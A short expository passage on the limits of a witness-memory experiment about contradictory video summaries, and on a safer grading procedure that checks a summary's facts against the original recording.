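
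The experiment has two limits as evidence about grading. Participants answered questions about the video, and they might have been more careful if they had been looking for mistakes in the summary. The researchers also tested a contradiction rather than an omission, so the result doesn't show whether a summary that left out the collision would make a witness forget it.

In the safer procedure, the grader reopens the recording and lists its essential facts, then looks for each one in the summary, and finally checks the summary's claims against the recording. For the accident clips, the first fact on the list would be that the car hit the pedestrian, and 19 of the 20 summaries would fail that check.
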